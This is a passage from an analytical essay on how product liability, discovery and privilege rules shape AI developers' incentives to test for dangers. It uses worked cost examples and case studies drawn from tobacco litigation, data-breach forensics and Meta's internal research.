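Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued in effect that q is close to zero for many chemicals. Someone who falls ill decades after exposure must produce scientific research showing that the product can cause the illness. The manufacturer is usually in the best position to do this research, and government programmes test few chemicals, so a manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability. If it does the research, it may create the evidence that plaintiffs lack. It also cannot rely on the state-of-the-art defence, because some states reject it and plaintiffs typically choose where to sue.

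Wagner used this to criticise Shavell's 1992 result. Even under strict liability, a plaintiff has to prove that the product caused her injury. Shavell assumed, mistakenly in Wagner's view, that plaintiffs could get that proof without the manufacturer's research. If victims in the example could prove causation for only 15% of the harm, not testing would cost the company 7.5 under strict liability, less than the 10 it would spend on testing and repair.

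Her main evidence is that manufacturers had done little testing. A 1984 study by the US National Research Council found enough information for at least a partial health assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, both heavily regulated, but only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. This is good evidence that companies don't test much unless someone makes them, but weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits stopped them, because a company that faced no liability would also save money by not testing.

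Wagner limited her argument to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. When a product injures people immediately, or causes a disease so rare that it points to one substance, victims can usually prove causation without the manufacturer's help. Causation is also easier to prove for some harms from AI. The dangerous painkiller advice, for example, would be in the user's chat history. Anxiety that builds up over months of conversation is much closer to the chemical harms Wagner described, and so is any harm where the victim never learns that an AI system was involved.

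Wagner (2004) later argued that companies with a lot at stake will also spend money to discredit public research that suggests they are causing harm. In the example, this could save the company money. When q is 0.3, not testing costs 15, so the company tests. If it could lower q to 0.1 by spending 2 on attacking other people's studies, not testing would cost only 7, including that 2, and the company would stop testing.

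### A repair that removes half the harm

Developers can often make a dangerous behaviour rarer without eliminating it. Suppose the repair still costs 50 but only reduces the harm from 500 to 250. If the company tests, society's expected cost is 35, made up of 5 for the test, 5 for the repair and 25 for the remaining harm. That is still much better than the expected cost of 50 without testing.

The company would now be releasing a product it knows to be dangerous, which exposes it to punitive damages. Let m be the average amount the company pays per dollar of known harm, so m is 1 if it pays only compensation. Under strict liability, testing costs the company 10 + 25m and not testing costs it 50, so it tests only if m is below 1.6.

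Relatively few punitive awards would raise m to that level. If juries awarded punitive damages of four times the compensation in 15% of cases, m would be 1.6. Above that, the company does better by not testing, even though the test would save society 15, and above 1.8 it would refuse the test even if it were free.

The distortion can also lead to too much testing. Suppose courts always hold a company liable if it didn't test, but treat the partial repair as reasonable care and charge nothing for the harm that remains, so m is zero. The company would pay up to 45 for the test, even though the test is worth no more than 20 to society, because testing and repairing also frees it from paying for harm that still happens. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence creates excessive incentives of this kind. Shavell's own paper compared several negligence rules,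 including some in which the court considered whether the injurer had become informed and others in which it considered only the care taken. He concluded that the incentive depends on such details.

Even without punitive damages, testing can cost a company more than not testing if the repair is incomplete. Suppose courts make the company pay ordinary compensation for the known harm that remains after the repair, but hold it liable for an untested flaw only with probability q. The company then tests when q is above 0.7, compared with 0.2 when the repair is complete. Incomplete repairs may matter more for AI than the risk of punitive damages, because they affect every danger that developers know how to reduce but not how to remove.

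Insurance can further weaken the incentive to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle studied risk-averse companies that can buy liability insurance at a fair price. They found that information about a danger can leave such a company worse off, even when the information is free. An uninformed company can buy insurance priced for the average risk, which protects it if its product turns out to be one of the dangerous ones. Once it learns that its product is dangerous, it's too late to insure against that possibility. The effect has limits in practice, because insurers commonly renew policies every year and can charge more after a bad claims record.

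### Disclosing results to customers

A company can also lose sales if customers learn about a bad test result. Economists first studied whether sellers would voluntarily reveal bad news by assuming that sellers weren't liable for harm.

*Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, starts with a case in which sellers would disclose their quality. If every seller knows its product's quality and can prove it, those with the best products will announce theirs. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers' products are worse, so the best of the remaining sellers announce too, and this continues until only the seller of the worst product is silent.

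This no longer holds if some sellers really don't know. In Golding's model, tests are sometimes inconclusive, and a seller with a bad result can pretend its test was inconclusive too. If buyers don't mind risk, Golding's equations imply that sellers with clear results hide the worst sixth of them when 4% of tests are inconclusive, and the worst third when 25% are. A seller is unlikely to get caught, because it "can always maintain that it never performed the test".

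Requiring companies to disclose what they know, an obvious remedy, can make them less willing to test. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) models the case where testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and disliked the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory and sellers obey, silence means the seller hasn't tested. Buyers hold that against it less, so it may choose not to test.

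Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, added a cost of testing that varies by company. No company knows at first how dangerous its product is, and customers can't tell whether a silent company hasn't tested or is hiding a bad result. The government can sometimes tell, because it can compel testimony under oath. If companies aren't liable for harm, more of them test when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. They can keep quiet about a bad result, and if they don't test, they lose sales because customers suspect them of hiding one.

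Either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies have but gives them less reason to gather it. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. In their model, the extra testing under voluntary disclosure helps customers only when the results are good, since companies hide bad ones. But the model's companies can't repair a product after learning how dangerous it is. A developer that finds and fixes a flaw does some good even if it never tells anyone, so the case for voluntary disclosure may be stronger than it is in the model, as long as companies have some other reason to make repairs.

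Under strict liability, it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory, because customers who expect full compensation don't mind the risk. Under negligence, the results are the same as without liability, because Polinsky and Shavell assume that every company meets the standard of care and so never has to pay. But their standard covers only how a company makes the product, not whether it tests the product or discloses what it finds, and the company decides how careful to be before it knows the danger. Their negligence result is therefore a poor guide to how courts act when they blame companies for dangers they should have discovered.

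Shavell was more favourable to mandatory disclosure in an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), which considers buyers and sellers who can investigate something's value before they trade. He found that voluntary disclosure encourages too much investigation, some of it for knowledge that doesn't make the thing more valuable, and that sellers should have to disclose what they find. Buyers, however, may not investigate at all unless they can keep their findings to themselves.

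*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* challenges the conclusion about sellers. Mandatory disclosure works perfectly if buyer and seller know equally little before the investigation, but not if the seller already knows more. AI developers usually do, because they have watched the model during training before they decide which formal tests to run. A team that suspects a problem with a model can choose not to test for it, and a rule that covers only test results would not require the team to disclose its suspicion.

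Heavier penalties for hiding information can also backfire. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages if it knew an estimate of an asset's value and didn't reveal it. Raising the damages, or the chance of getting caught, leads the seller to reveal its estimate less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset sold without an estimate. That effect couldn't arise when the victims took no part in the sale, such as people whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted cyberattack, because they have no influence on the price.

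### Choosing between two tests

Real tests miss some hazards, and making them reliable can be very expensive. Wagner quotes a calculation that it would take three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones to show, with 95% confidence, that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Companies therefore have to choose among imperfect tests, and the law can affect their choice.

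This example uses the same flaw as before, which has a 10% chance of existing and causes 500 of harm, and the same repair, which costs 50 and works completely. The company can now choose between two tests, whose figures are also invented. The standard test costs 1 and finds 20% of flaws. Courts accept it as evidence of care, so running it cuts the chance that the company has to pay for a missed flaw from 0.5 to 0.1. The exploratory test, which might be several weeks of open-ended red teaming, costs 5 and finds 80% of flaws, but leaves that chance at 0.5. A company that runs both tests still finds 80%.

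A company that runs only the standard test pays $1 million for it. It has a 2% chance of finding a flaw and paying $50 million for the repair, which adds $1 million to its expected cost. It also has an 8% chance of missing a flaw, and in a tenth of those cases it pays $500 million, which adds $4 million. Its total expected cost is $6 million. Society's is $42 million, because missed flaws cause harm whether or not a court makes anyone pay for it. The same method gives the rest of this table, in millions of dollars.

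| Tests run | Cost to the company | Cost to the company if only running both brings the legal benefit | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Standard only | 6 | 22 | 42 |
| Exploratory only | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Both | 11 | 11 | 20 |

The company runs only the standard test, which is the worst choice for society apart from not testing at all. It looks for the flaw and repairs what it finds, so it isn't practising strategic ignorance. The exploratory test isn't too expensive either. If the standard test brought no legal benefit, running it alone would cost the company 22, and the company would choose the exploratory test, which would cost it 14. In this example, the legal reward for work that looks careful raises society's cost from 19 to 42.

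The company drops the exploratory test only if the standard test cuts the chance of liability below about 0.27. At 0.3, it would run both tests, at a cost of 13. So the worry about defensible tests is most serious if courts treat the usual benchmarks as close to a complete defence, as the Noema article on jailbreaks predicted they would.

Suppose the law gives the benefit only to companies that run both tests. Running both then becomes a company's cheapest choice, at 11, and society's cost falls from 42 to 20. That is 1 more than with the exploratory test alone, because the standard test adds to the cost but finds nothing extra.

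This solution requires someone to judge whether a company's exploratory testing was real. If the company could satisfy a court with a token exercise that cost 1 and found nothing new, it would pay 7 in total and skip the serious testing. Exploratory testing is especially easy to fake because it has no fixed protocol that an outsider could check.

AI developers may also favour pass/fail safety tests with their customers in mind, rather than a possible lawsuit. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who don't know the quality of what they are selling and can choose a costly test and whether to publish the result. It concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. Raising the standard for a pass could give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests.

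### Costs and motives outside the example

The company in these examples loses nothing from the flaw except what a court makes it pay. A real developer could also lose customers after an accident, and a model that leaks or sabotages its developer's systems hurts the developer directly. If the flaw would cost the company more than 100 in these ways, it would run the perfect test even if ignorance were a complete legal excuse. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to look for dangers to themselves than for dangers to strangers. But concern for reputation can also discourage testing if the company expects a bad result to leak.

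A company also can't pay more than it owns. If its assets are worth less than 100, strict liability doesn't make the perfect test worthwhile, because the company would go bankrupt before paying for most of the harm. The largest AI developers have far more than that, but a pandemic could cause more harm than any company could pay for. Liability would then give even a very rich developer too little reason to test.

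A developer that finds a flaw can withhold or withdraw the product. In the example where a repair removes only half the harm, this protects the company from punitive damages. If giving up the product would cost the company less than 450, it gains from testing however high m is. Giving up a minor feature may cost that little, but giving up a flagship model that brings in billions of dollars probably wouldn't.

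Finally, several people influence the decision, and they don't all aim to minimize the company's costs. Researchers may insist on a test because they think it would be wrong to release the model without it. If a manager refuses, the researchers may resign or tell a journalist, which would make it easier for a plaintiff to show that the company should have known about the risk. But a manager who has promised a release date may cancel a test that would have saved the company money.

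## How test results become evidence and what lawyers advise

A company's chance of having to pay for a flaw depends largely on what the plaintiff's lawyers can find in its files. Take the chatbot company that knew its product sometimes recommended dangerous doses of a painkiller. Suppose one of its red-teamers wrote in her team's chat channel in March that the chatbot had done this in four out of ten long conversations, and that she wouldn't release it. Nobody answered. The company released the chatbot in June, and a user suffered liver damage in October.

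### From chat message to courtroom exhibit

For several months the company is usually free to delete the message. Its duty to preserve evidence begins when it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, perhaps when the user writes to complain in November. If the chat software had already erased the message under a 90-day limit, the company has probably done nothing wrong. If an employee erases it after the complaint and nobody can recover it, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets the judge order steps to repair the harm to the plaintiff's case. If the company erased the message to keep it from her, the judge may tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to the company.

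Once the user sues, her lawyers can ask for every document about tests of the chatbot's medical advice. Federal discovery rules entitle them to any unprivileged material relevant to either side's case, even if it would be inadmissible at trial, as long as the burden of producing it is proportionate. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out these rules in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), a suit claiming that Workday's hiring software is more likely to reject applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. The plaintiffs asked for the group membership data that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed, and the judge accepted this and denied the request because discovery only covers existing records.

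Informal messages get no special protection. In October 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give authors and news publishers its Slack messages and emails about training data and the deletion of pirated books. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025), she found that most of the documents didn't qualify as legal advice. The case concerned copyright, but the same rules apply to a red-teamer's warning.

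The user's lawyers can then question the red-teamer under oath in a deposition. They will ask what she saw, who read her message and why nobody replied. If her manager testifies that he never noticed the message, the lawyers can show him the thumbs-up he left on it. His seniority also matters, because California allows punitive damages against a corporation only if someone senior enough was responsible.

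At trial the company might object that the message is hearsay, a statement made outside court. The objection would probably fail, because an employee's statement about her own work counts as the company's statement when an opponent uses it against the company. The plaintiff can also use the message just to show that the company had a warning. The judge could still exclude it as unfairly prejudicial, but that is unlikely for a warning about the fault that injured the user. Most US civil cases settle before trial, and because of the message the company would have to pay more to settle.

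### Fixes after an accident

If the company fixes the chatbot in November, after the complaint, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops the user from presenting the fix as proof that the company was negligent, that the chatbot was defective or that it needed a warning. Without such a rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would look like an admission of fault. The user can still present the fix for other purposes, such as proving that a fix was feasible if the company disputes it.

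Rule 407 covers only measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. The red-teamer's message was a warning rather than a repair, and it came before the injury, so the rule doesn't exclude it. Many federal courts also hold that the rule doesn't cover an investigation that leads to a repair. If the company runs fifty tests after the complaint and then updates the model, the jury may hear about the tests but not the update. California's state courts go further and admit later repairs in strict liability cases.

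Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars an injured person from using a fix made after her injury to prove that the company was at fault. Frequent updates make the rule less useful to AI developers. If a company fixes a model in November and a user is injured in December by an old version that a business customer still runs, the rule doesn't stop her from using the fix as evidence, because it came before her injury. Rule 407 therefore protects a company that fixes a problem after an accident more than one that fixes a problem it found in testing.

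### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice. The privilege can extend to communications with technical experts if a lawyer needs their help to advise a client. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent with a substantial need for this material can sometimes obtain it, though courts strongly protect lawyers' opinions.

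Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that a client can refuse to reveal what it told its lawyer, but can't hide a relevant fact by telling a lawyer about it. Lawyers writing for IAPP apply this to red teaming. Even if a test report is privileged, opposing lawyers can question employees about what the system can do, including employees who learned it only from the report.

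The red-teamer's message isn't protected, because she was telling colleagues about her work. Forwarding it to the legal department afterwards wouldn't change that. A company that wants to keep test results confidential has to involve lawyers from the start, and two recent cases show how much the lawyers have to do.

OpenAI tried to withhold a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs, much like a log a red-teamer might keep. According to HaystackID's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, an in-house lawyer had advised staff to work together on copyright compliance, and OpenAI said the prompts followed from this advice. Favro explains in *AI Governance* that the court decided the spreadsheet was a business document and that the lawyers' apparent involvement didn't make it privileged.

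Workday did better in May 2026, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that the data, code and results of its bias tests were all privileged. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lists the facts that persuaded her. Workday said that its lawyers had selected the test data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had never given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs had relied on *Upjohn*, but Beeler reasoned that the lawyers' choice of data could reveal their thinking. The district judge approved her order in June, though it doesn't bind other courts.

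Workday had also published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit didn't waive the privilege. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a law-firm newsletter, warns that a company does risk losing the privilege if it argues in court that its tests found no bias. A privileged test is therefore poorly suited to defending the company, which can't use the result as proof of care while hiding the data. A developer that wants both secrecy and proof has a reason to run presentable tests for outsiders and more searching ones for its lawyers.

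Plaintiffs can also keep their tests confidential. Authors suing OpenAI attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint. OpenAI then asked for all their prompts and outputs, including those that didn't support their claims. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that the court protected the testing.

A company may not know for months whether a claim of privilege will hold. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to disclose its lawyers' communications about deleting two datasets of pirated books. According to JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved*, she did so partly because she found that OpenAI had waived privilege by saying it deleted the datasets because it wasn't using them. A district judge reversed the order in February 2026, finding that OpenAI hadn't disclosed anything privileged, as MLex's *OpenAI discussions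 about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026) reported. Privilege also doesn't cover advice that furthers a crime or fraud, an exception plaintiffs have invoked against tobacco companies and Meta.

### Advice on red teaming under privilege

Lawyers writing for IAPP in 2024 recommend separating red teaming for legal advice from red teaming for business purposes. They base this on the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after a data breach and successfully claimed privilege for the one that outside lawyers directed. They suggest that outside lawyers either do the legal red teaming themselves or hire testers, preferably from a different firm than the one that did the business testing. They also advise connecting each finding in a report to a legal question and sharing the results only with employees who need them to deal with the legal risk. They write that the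 safest course is to give regulators and the public nothing from the legal red teaming, or as little as possible.

This shows what lawyers recommend, but AI laboratories may not follow the advice. Following it would make a test less informative in some ways. For example, an engineer who might recognise the same fault in the next model wouldn't be on the distribution list for the results. The advice also suits tests for some dangers better than others. A lawyer can credibly commission a test for copyright infringement or job discrimination, because specific laws cover them. The IAPP article acknowledges that privilege is harder to claim for general testing with no defined regulatory context. If three virologists spent a week freely testing an unreleased model, the developer would find it difficult to present their work as legal research.

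Frontier developers would also find it hard to follow this advice while publishing system cards, because disclosing a summary of a privileged report can waive protection for the underlying material. OpenAI and Anthropic publish hundreds of pages of results and share unreleased models with outside testers, so they probably don't treat most of that work as privileged. They could still run separate confidential tests and leave them out of their system cards. Privilege is also harder to claim for testing that regulation requires, because a plaintiff can argue that the company would have done it anyway.

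### Forensic reports after a data breach

Cybersecurity research shows what companies and their lawyers do in practice. After a data breach, a company usually hires forensic investigators to find out how the attackers got in, and its lawyers often supervise them in the hope of keeping the findings privileged. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews about this work with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators between 2020 and 2022. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. They took notes instead of recording because early discussions had shown that recording would make people uncomfortable or lead them to withdraw. They later sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

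None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally advised against it. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to record everything the company had done wrong. Several lawyers were less likely to want a report if the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, so companies were least likely to document the breaches that offered the most lessons.

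Many lawyers blamed court decisions that had forced companies to hand over such reports, particularly one against Capital One in 2020. One lawyer had obtained written reports about 75% of the time before that decision and at most 25% of the time afterwards. In January 2021 another federal court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to produce its report on a cyberattack that had exposed a former client's information, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Court Orders Production of Data Breach Forensic Report* (2021). Clark Hill had claimed that it ran separate legal and business investigations. Proskauer's *Lessons from Wengui v. Clark Hill* took the decision to mean that "papered arrangements using attorneys" aren't enough. By 2025 lawyers at Greenberg Traurig were telling clients to assume that privilege wouldn't cover communications with a forensic firm, according to Dissent's *Privilege Under Pressure*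 (2025).

When investigators did write reports, lawyers edited them. One lawyer allowed "no adjectives, no adverbs". The same lawyer kept recommendations out, because a client might carry out three of nine suggestions and later suffer a breach that one of the other six would have prevented. Some lawyers thought a spoken briefing was good enough. Investigators disagreed, saying that employees leave and that reading out 7,000 internet addresses to block is no use. They also said security staff found it harder to get funding for improvements without a written recommendation to show management.

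Concern about privilege affected the investigations as well as the paperwork. Many lawyers preferred to hire a new forensic firm because one with an existing contract looked more like an ordinary business supplier. The new firm then had to learn the client's systems during the emergency. Investigators were also wary of proposing tests the lawyers had not requested. This wariness may be the study's most worrying finding for AI testing, because a missing test is harder to notice than a toned-down report.

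Schwarcz and colleagues found a weaker effect on security assessments done before a breach. Lawyers removed dramatic language from these too, and one told a security firm to leave an alarming assessment in draft. But most of the people who discussed the question thought the risk of companies avoiding such assessments was more theoretical than real, because preventing an attack mattered far more than keeping a bad document out of court, though some lawyers disagreed.

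The study can't establish how common these practices are or what caused them, as its authors acknowledge. Both main groups of respondents also had a commercial interest in their answers, since investigators sell reports and lawyers sell confidentiality. The researchers didn't interview companies' own general counsel, who might have known about assessments that never took place.

A developer testing an unreleased model is in much the same position as a company assessing its security before a breach. On this evidence, lawyers are more likely to change how the developer describes a danger than to stop it from looking for one. Once people have sued over the same kind of harm, the developer is more like a company that has already been breached. A developer defending a case about dangerous medical advice knows that opposing lawyers will ask for its next test of medical advice, much as a breached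 company expects them to ask for its forensic report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major AI claim, which would give companies a financial reason to write one.

### Why some engineers don't read patents

US patent law offers an older example of people avoiding information because it could be used against them in court. A company that infringes a patent owes damages even if it had never heard of the patent. If it infringed willfully, which normally requires that it knew about the patent, the judge can award up to three times the damages under section 284 of the Patent Act. Lawyers have therefore often advised engineers not to read other companies' patents. In a 2003 report, the US Federal Trade Commission recorded companies saying they avoided competitors' patents for this reason, and warned that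 they could duplicate work and miss ways to avoid infringement as a result.

The advice not to read patents shows that a penalty for knowledge can change how engineers work, even when ignorance protects only against the extra damages. But an engineer can usually do her job without reading patents, and her company may never come across most of those relevant to its product. An AI developer that stops testing loses information it needs to make the model work and the chance to fix a dangerous fault before anyone is hurt. The patent example is therefore more relevant to tests with no commercial use. A company may need to know whether its coding agent deletes customers' files, but it could sell a chatbot for years without learning whether long use makes people more anxious.

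### When a written warning leads to action

The chance that a warning will surface in court can also make a company more careful. *The 6D effect*, a blog post addressed to people working on frontier AI, argues that a single email about a danger can do this, especially if an employee wrote it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) develop the argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that a company has a reason to deal with a danger if outsiders can examine its records of it, but that it has a reason to discourage such records if nothing requires it to keep them. They quote a 2016 FindLaw article warning companies that a well-meaning engineer who emails her supervisor about a possible fault may later implicate the company.

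Both works cite the Ford Pinto case, in which Ford's own crash tests helped justify punitive damages. In November 2023, a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of *Hardwick v. 3M*, a suit over long-lasting industrial chemicals, because Hardwick hadn't shown that any of the companies he sued had made the chemicals in his blood. The blog post wrongly presents it as a case 3M lost because it had known about the risks for decades. Proof that a company knew about a danger doesn't help a plaintiff who can't connect the company to the injury.

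The cost of a repair partly determines whether the prospect of discovery makes a company careful or silent. In a hypothetical case, a flaw will cause $500 million of harm unless the company spends $50 million to repair it. The victims have a 5% chance of winning in court if no employee has written a warning about the flaw, and a 60% chance if one has. Leaving the flaw alone therefore costs the company an expected $25 million without a warning and $300 million with one. Once the warning is in its files, the company makes the repair. But it would have been $25 million better off without the warning, so it has a reason to discourage employees from writing warnings.

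If the repair cost $10 million, the company would make it with or without a written warning, and would have no reason to discourage one. If it cost $400 million, the company would leave the flaw unrepaired either way, and the warning would add $275 million to its expected costs. A warning changes the company's decision only when the repair costs between $25 million and $300 million, and in that range the company would prefer no warning. The effect that Casper and colleagues describe therefore depends on people putting warnings in writing even when that is against the company's interest, or on a law that requires them to.

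Employees often have their own reasons to put problems in writing. The red-teamer may want to protect users, or to be able to show later that she raised the alarm. She also needs to tell the engineers in writing which prompts produced the dangerous advice, because they can't easily reproduce the fault from a conversation. A vague worry is easier to leave unrecorded, because nobody needs a written record to start fixing it.

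The company can also make the record less damaging by answering the warning. If her manager had replied the next day, and the channel showed a fix and a successful retest, the same message would have been evidence of care. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, notes that information about AI systems can help injured people bring cases and help developers show that their processes were defensible. A prompt reply is useful only if the company can do something about the danger. If nobody knows how to fix it and the company intends to release the model anyway, its lawyers have more reason to prefer that employees raise the problem by phone rather than in writing.

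## How tobacco companies and Meta handled research on harm

Scientists at the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson and at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, studied whether their company's products hurt people. Lawyers became involved because plaintiffs could use the findings in court. The public rarely learns what a company's lawyers told its scientists, but it has learned a good deal about Brown and Williamson because a paralegal secretly copied the company's files. It has also learned something about Meta because former researchers testified against the company and judges read messages that it had tried to withhold.

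### Brown and Williamson's files

In 1994 someone anonymously mailed about 4,000 pages of Brown and Williamson's documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and a prominent critic of the tobacco industry. Glantz and four colleagues described the documents the next year in the medical journal *JAMA*. *Lawyer Control of Internal Scientific Research to Protect Against Products Liability Lawsuits* (Hanauer, Slade and colleagues, 1995) is the article on the company's own science.

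Much of this research came from Brown and Williamson's parent company, British American Tobacco (BAT), which studied the biological effects of smoke in Europe and shared its reports with the subsidiary. An American smoker who sued Brown and Williamson could demand those reports in discovery. In 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer who defended cigarette companies, warned Brown and Williamson's counsel that BAT's scientists were too candid about smoking and disease. He explained that their statements could prove the company had actual knowledge of the danger, which would help a smoker win compensation and might support punitive damages. Hardy was writing in confidence to a client, so his letter is good evidence that the real concern was liability.

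Kendrick Wells, an in-house lawyer, recommended in 1979 that the law department take formal control of BAT's scientific reports, because this would strengthen a claim of privilege. Only the paperwork would change, since research staff would still be able to read the reports and use them for the same work.

In 1985 Wells marked documents for removal from the research department's files, including studies from a BAT series called Janus, which tested the effects of smoke residue on mice. He suggested telling staff that this was a clear-out of "deadwood" and that nobody should make notes or lists. The company would then consider shipping the boxed documents to BAT. The memo describes this plan but doesn't prove that anyone shipped the documents.

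Hanauer and colleagues also concluded that lawyers had steered scientists away from some health research that might hurt the industry in court. There is less evidence for this than for the hiding of documents, because an experiment that nobody ran leaves few records. In a companion article on research the industry paid outsiders to do, Bero, Barnes and colleagues found that lawyers had picked some of the projects themselves, partly for their value in lawsuits.

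The federal government later sued the major cigarette companies for racketeering, and both sides presented evidence for about nine months. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for decades and that their lawyers had been deeply involved, including in decisions about research. Her findings are harder to dismiss than the stolen papers, because the paralegal probably copied whatever looked most incriminating and the *JAMA* authors were hardly neutral.

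For about four decades, cigarette makers paid nothing to the smokers who sued them. Secrecy was one reason, and another was that many jurors thought smokers had chosen to take the risk. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. An executive in 1970 who cared only about profits might still have thought Hardy's advice was sound, because that settlement was 28 years away.

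### What Meta's researchers told the Senate

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021, and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general began investigating after newspaper reports, beginning with the *Journal*'s. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023.

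Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former researchers who had worked on Meta's virtual reality headsets, described what happened inside the company after the leak. They testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in September 2025 and later answered senators' questions in writing. They were among six current and former employees who gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents.

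In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn wrote that lawyers reviewed all research on "sensitive" subjects, such as harm to children, at every stage from design to the sharing of results. They told him that some studies couldn't go ahead because having the knowledge would be "risky" for Meta. Other studies could go ahead only with less incriminating data or without analyses that might make a product look harmful. Lawyers also controlled how he wrote up his findings and who could read them. He added that they edited the results in nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures.

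Savage was the only researcher on Meta's headsets who specialised in young users. Meta was planning to lower the minimum age from 13 to 10, so she needed to study children aged 10 to 12. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, she says that the lawyer assigned to her took several months just to find a way to do this, and that the lawyers never gave permission. They also stopped her from doing original research on what was happening to children in virtual reality, so she searched public app reviews for descriptions of children being hurt.

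This is about as close as either case comes to a record of lawyers cancelling a safety study. If Savage is right, Meta lost information it needed for an upcoming decision, and the app reviews were a poor substitute because they covered only incidents that someone had chosen to post.

Meta disputes all this. In statements to *The Washington Post* that Savage quotes, it said that lawyers advise but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to pursue. It described the changes after Haugen's leak as a way to keep research accurate and high-quality. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022.

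The 180 studies are good evidence that Meta kept looking for problems, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. Sattizahn and his fellow whistleblowers ran many of them. But the number doesn't show which questions researchers were allowed to ask. Savage points out that Meta could approve a study and never carry it out, as happened with Project Horton, her proposal for research on checking users' ages. Meta said research leaders dropped it because parental controls and a birth-date check were already on the way. Savage replied that the parental controls had come out before the project was approved. It would be more useful to know how many proposals lawyers rejected, and why, than how many were approved, but neither side has given the number rejected.

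Some of the lawyers' instructions may have had an innocent explanation. Researchers in Germany got information about sexual harm to a younger child when they interviewed a mother and her older son, and Meta erased it. The company told the *Post* that a deletion of this kind would have been meant to comply with privacy laws on data about children under 13. Sattizahn and Savage say those laws didn't apply, because the mother had consented and the team had recorded nothing that could identify the child. Even if they are right, a cautious lawyer might have ordered the deletion for the child's sake, so the episode is weaker evidence of motive than Savage's account is.

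Fear of lawsuits is also hard to separate from fear of bad publicity. Savage recalls a lawyer telling her that the new process was meant to "mitigate risk" to Meta. She also heard from the same lawyer and from research managers that it would protect researchers if their work leaked. Haugen's leak had hurt Meta before any state sued, so even a company with no legal exposure might have tightened its rules.

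Brian Boland, a former Meta vice president, has also said that the company's research teams lost their freedom. But he left in 2020, before the leak, so Sattizahn and Savage are better witnesses to what changed after it.

### Four sets of messages and four judges

Meta's lawyers gave some of their advice to researchers, who then discussed it in chat messages. Meta handed four documents containing such messages to the District of Columbia, which was suing it over harm to teenagers, and later took them back, claiming privilege. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over the same issue.

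Judge Yvonne Williams described four documents in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits. The fourth concerned a presentation for executives on harmful content that teenagers were seeing. Williams noted that the lawyers had used words such as "remove," "block" and "limit".

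On October 23, 2025, Williams ruled that Meta couldn't withhold the messages. She applied the crime-fraud exception to privilege, which in the District extends to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". She needed only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for belief, and found it in the timing and content of the messages, which suggested that Meta had sought and followed advice on how to obscure its liability during a lawsuit. She noted in a footnote that she hadn't decided whether Meta did this.

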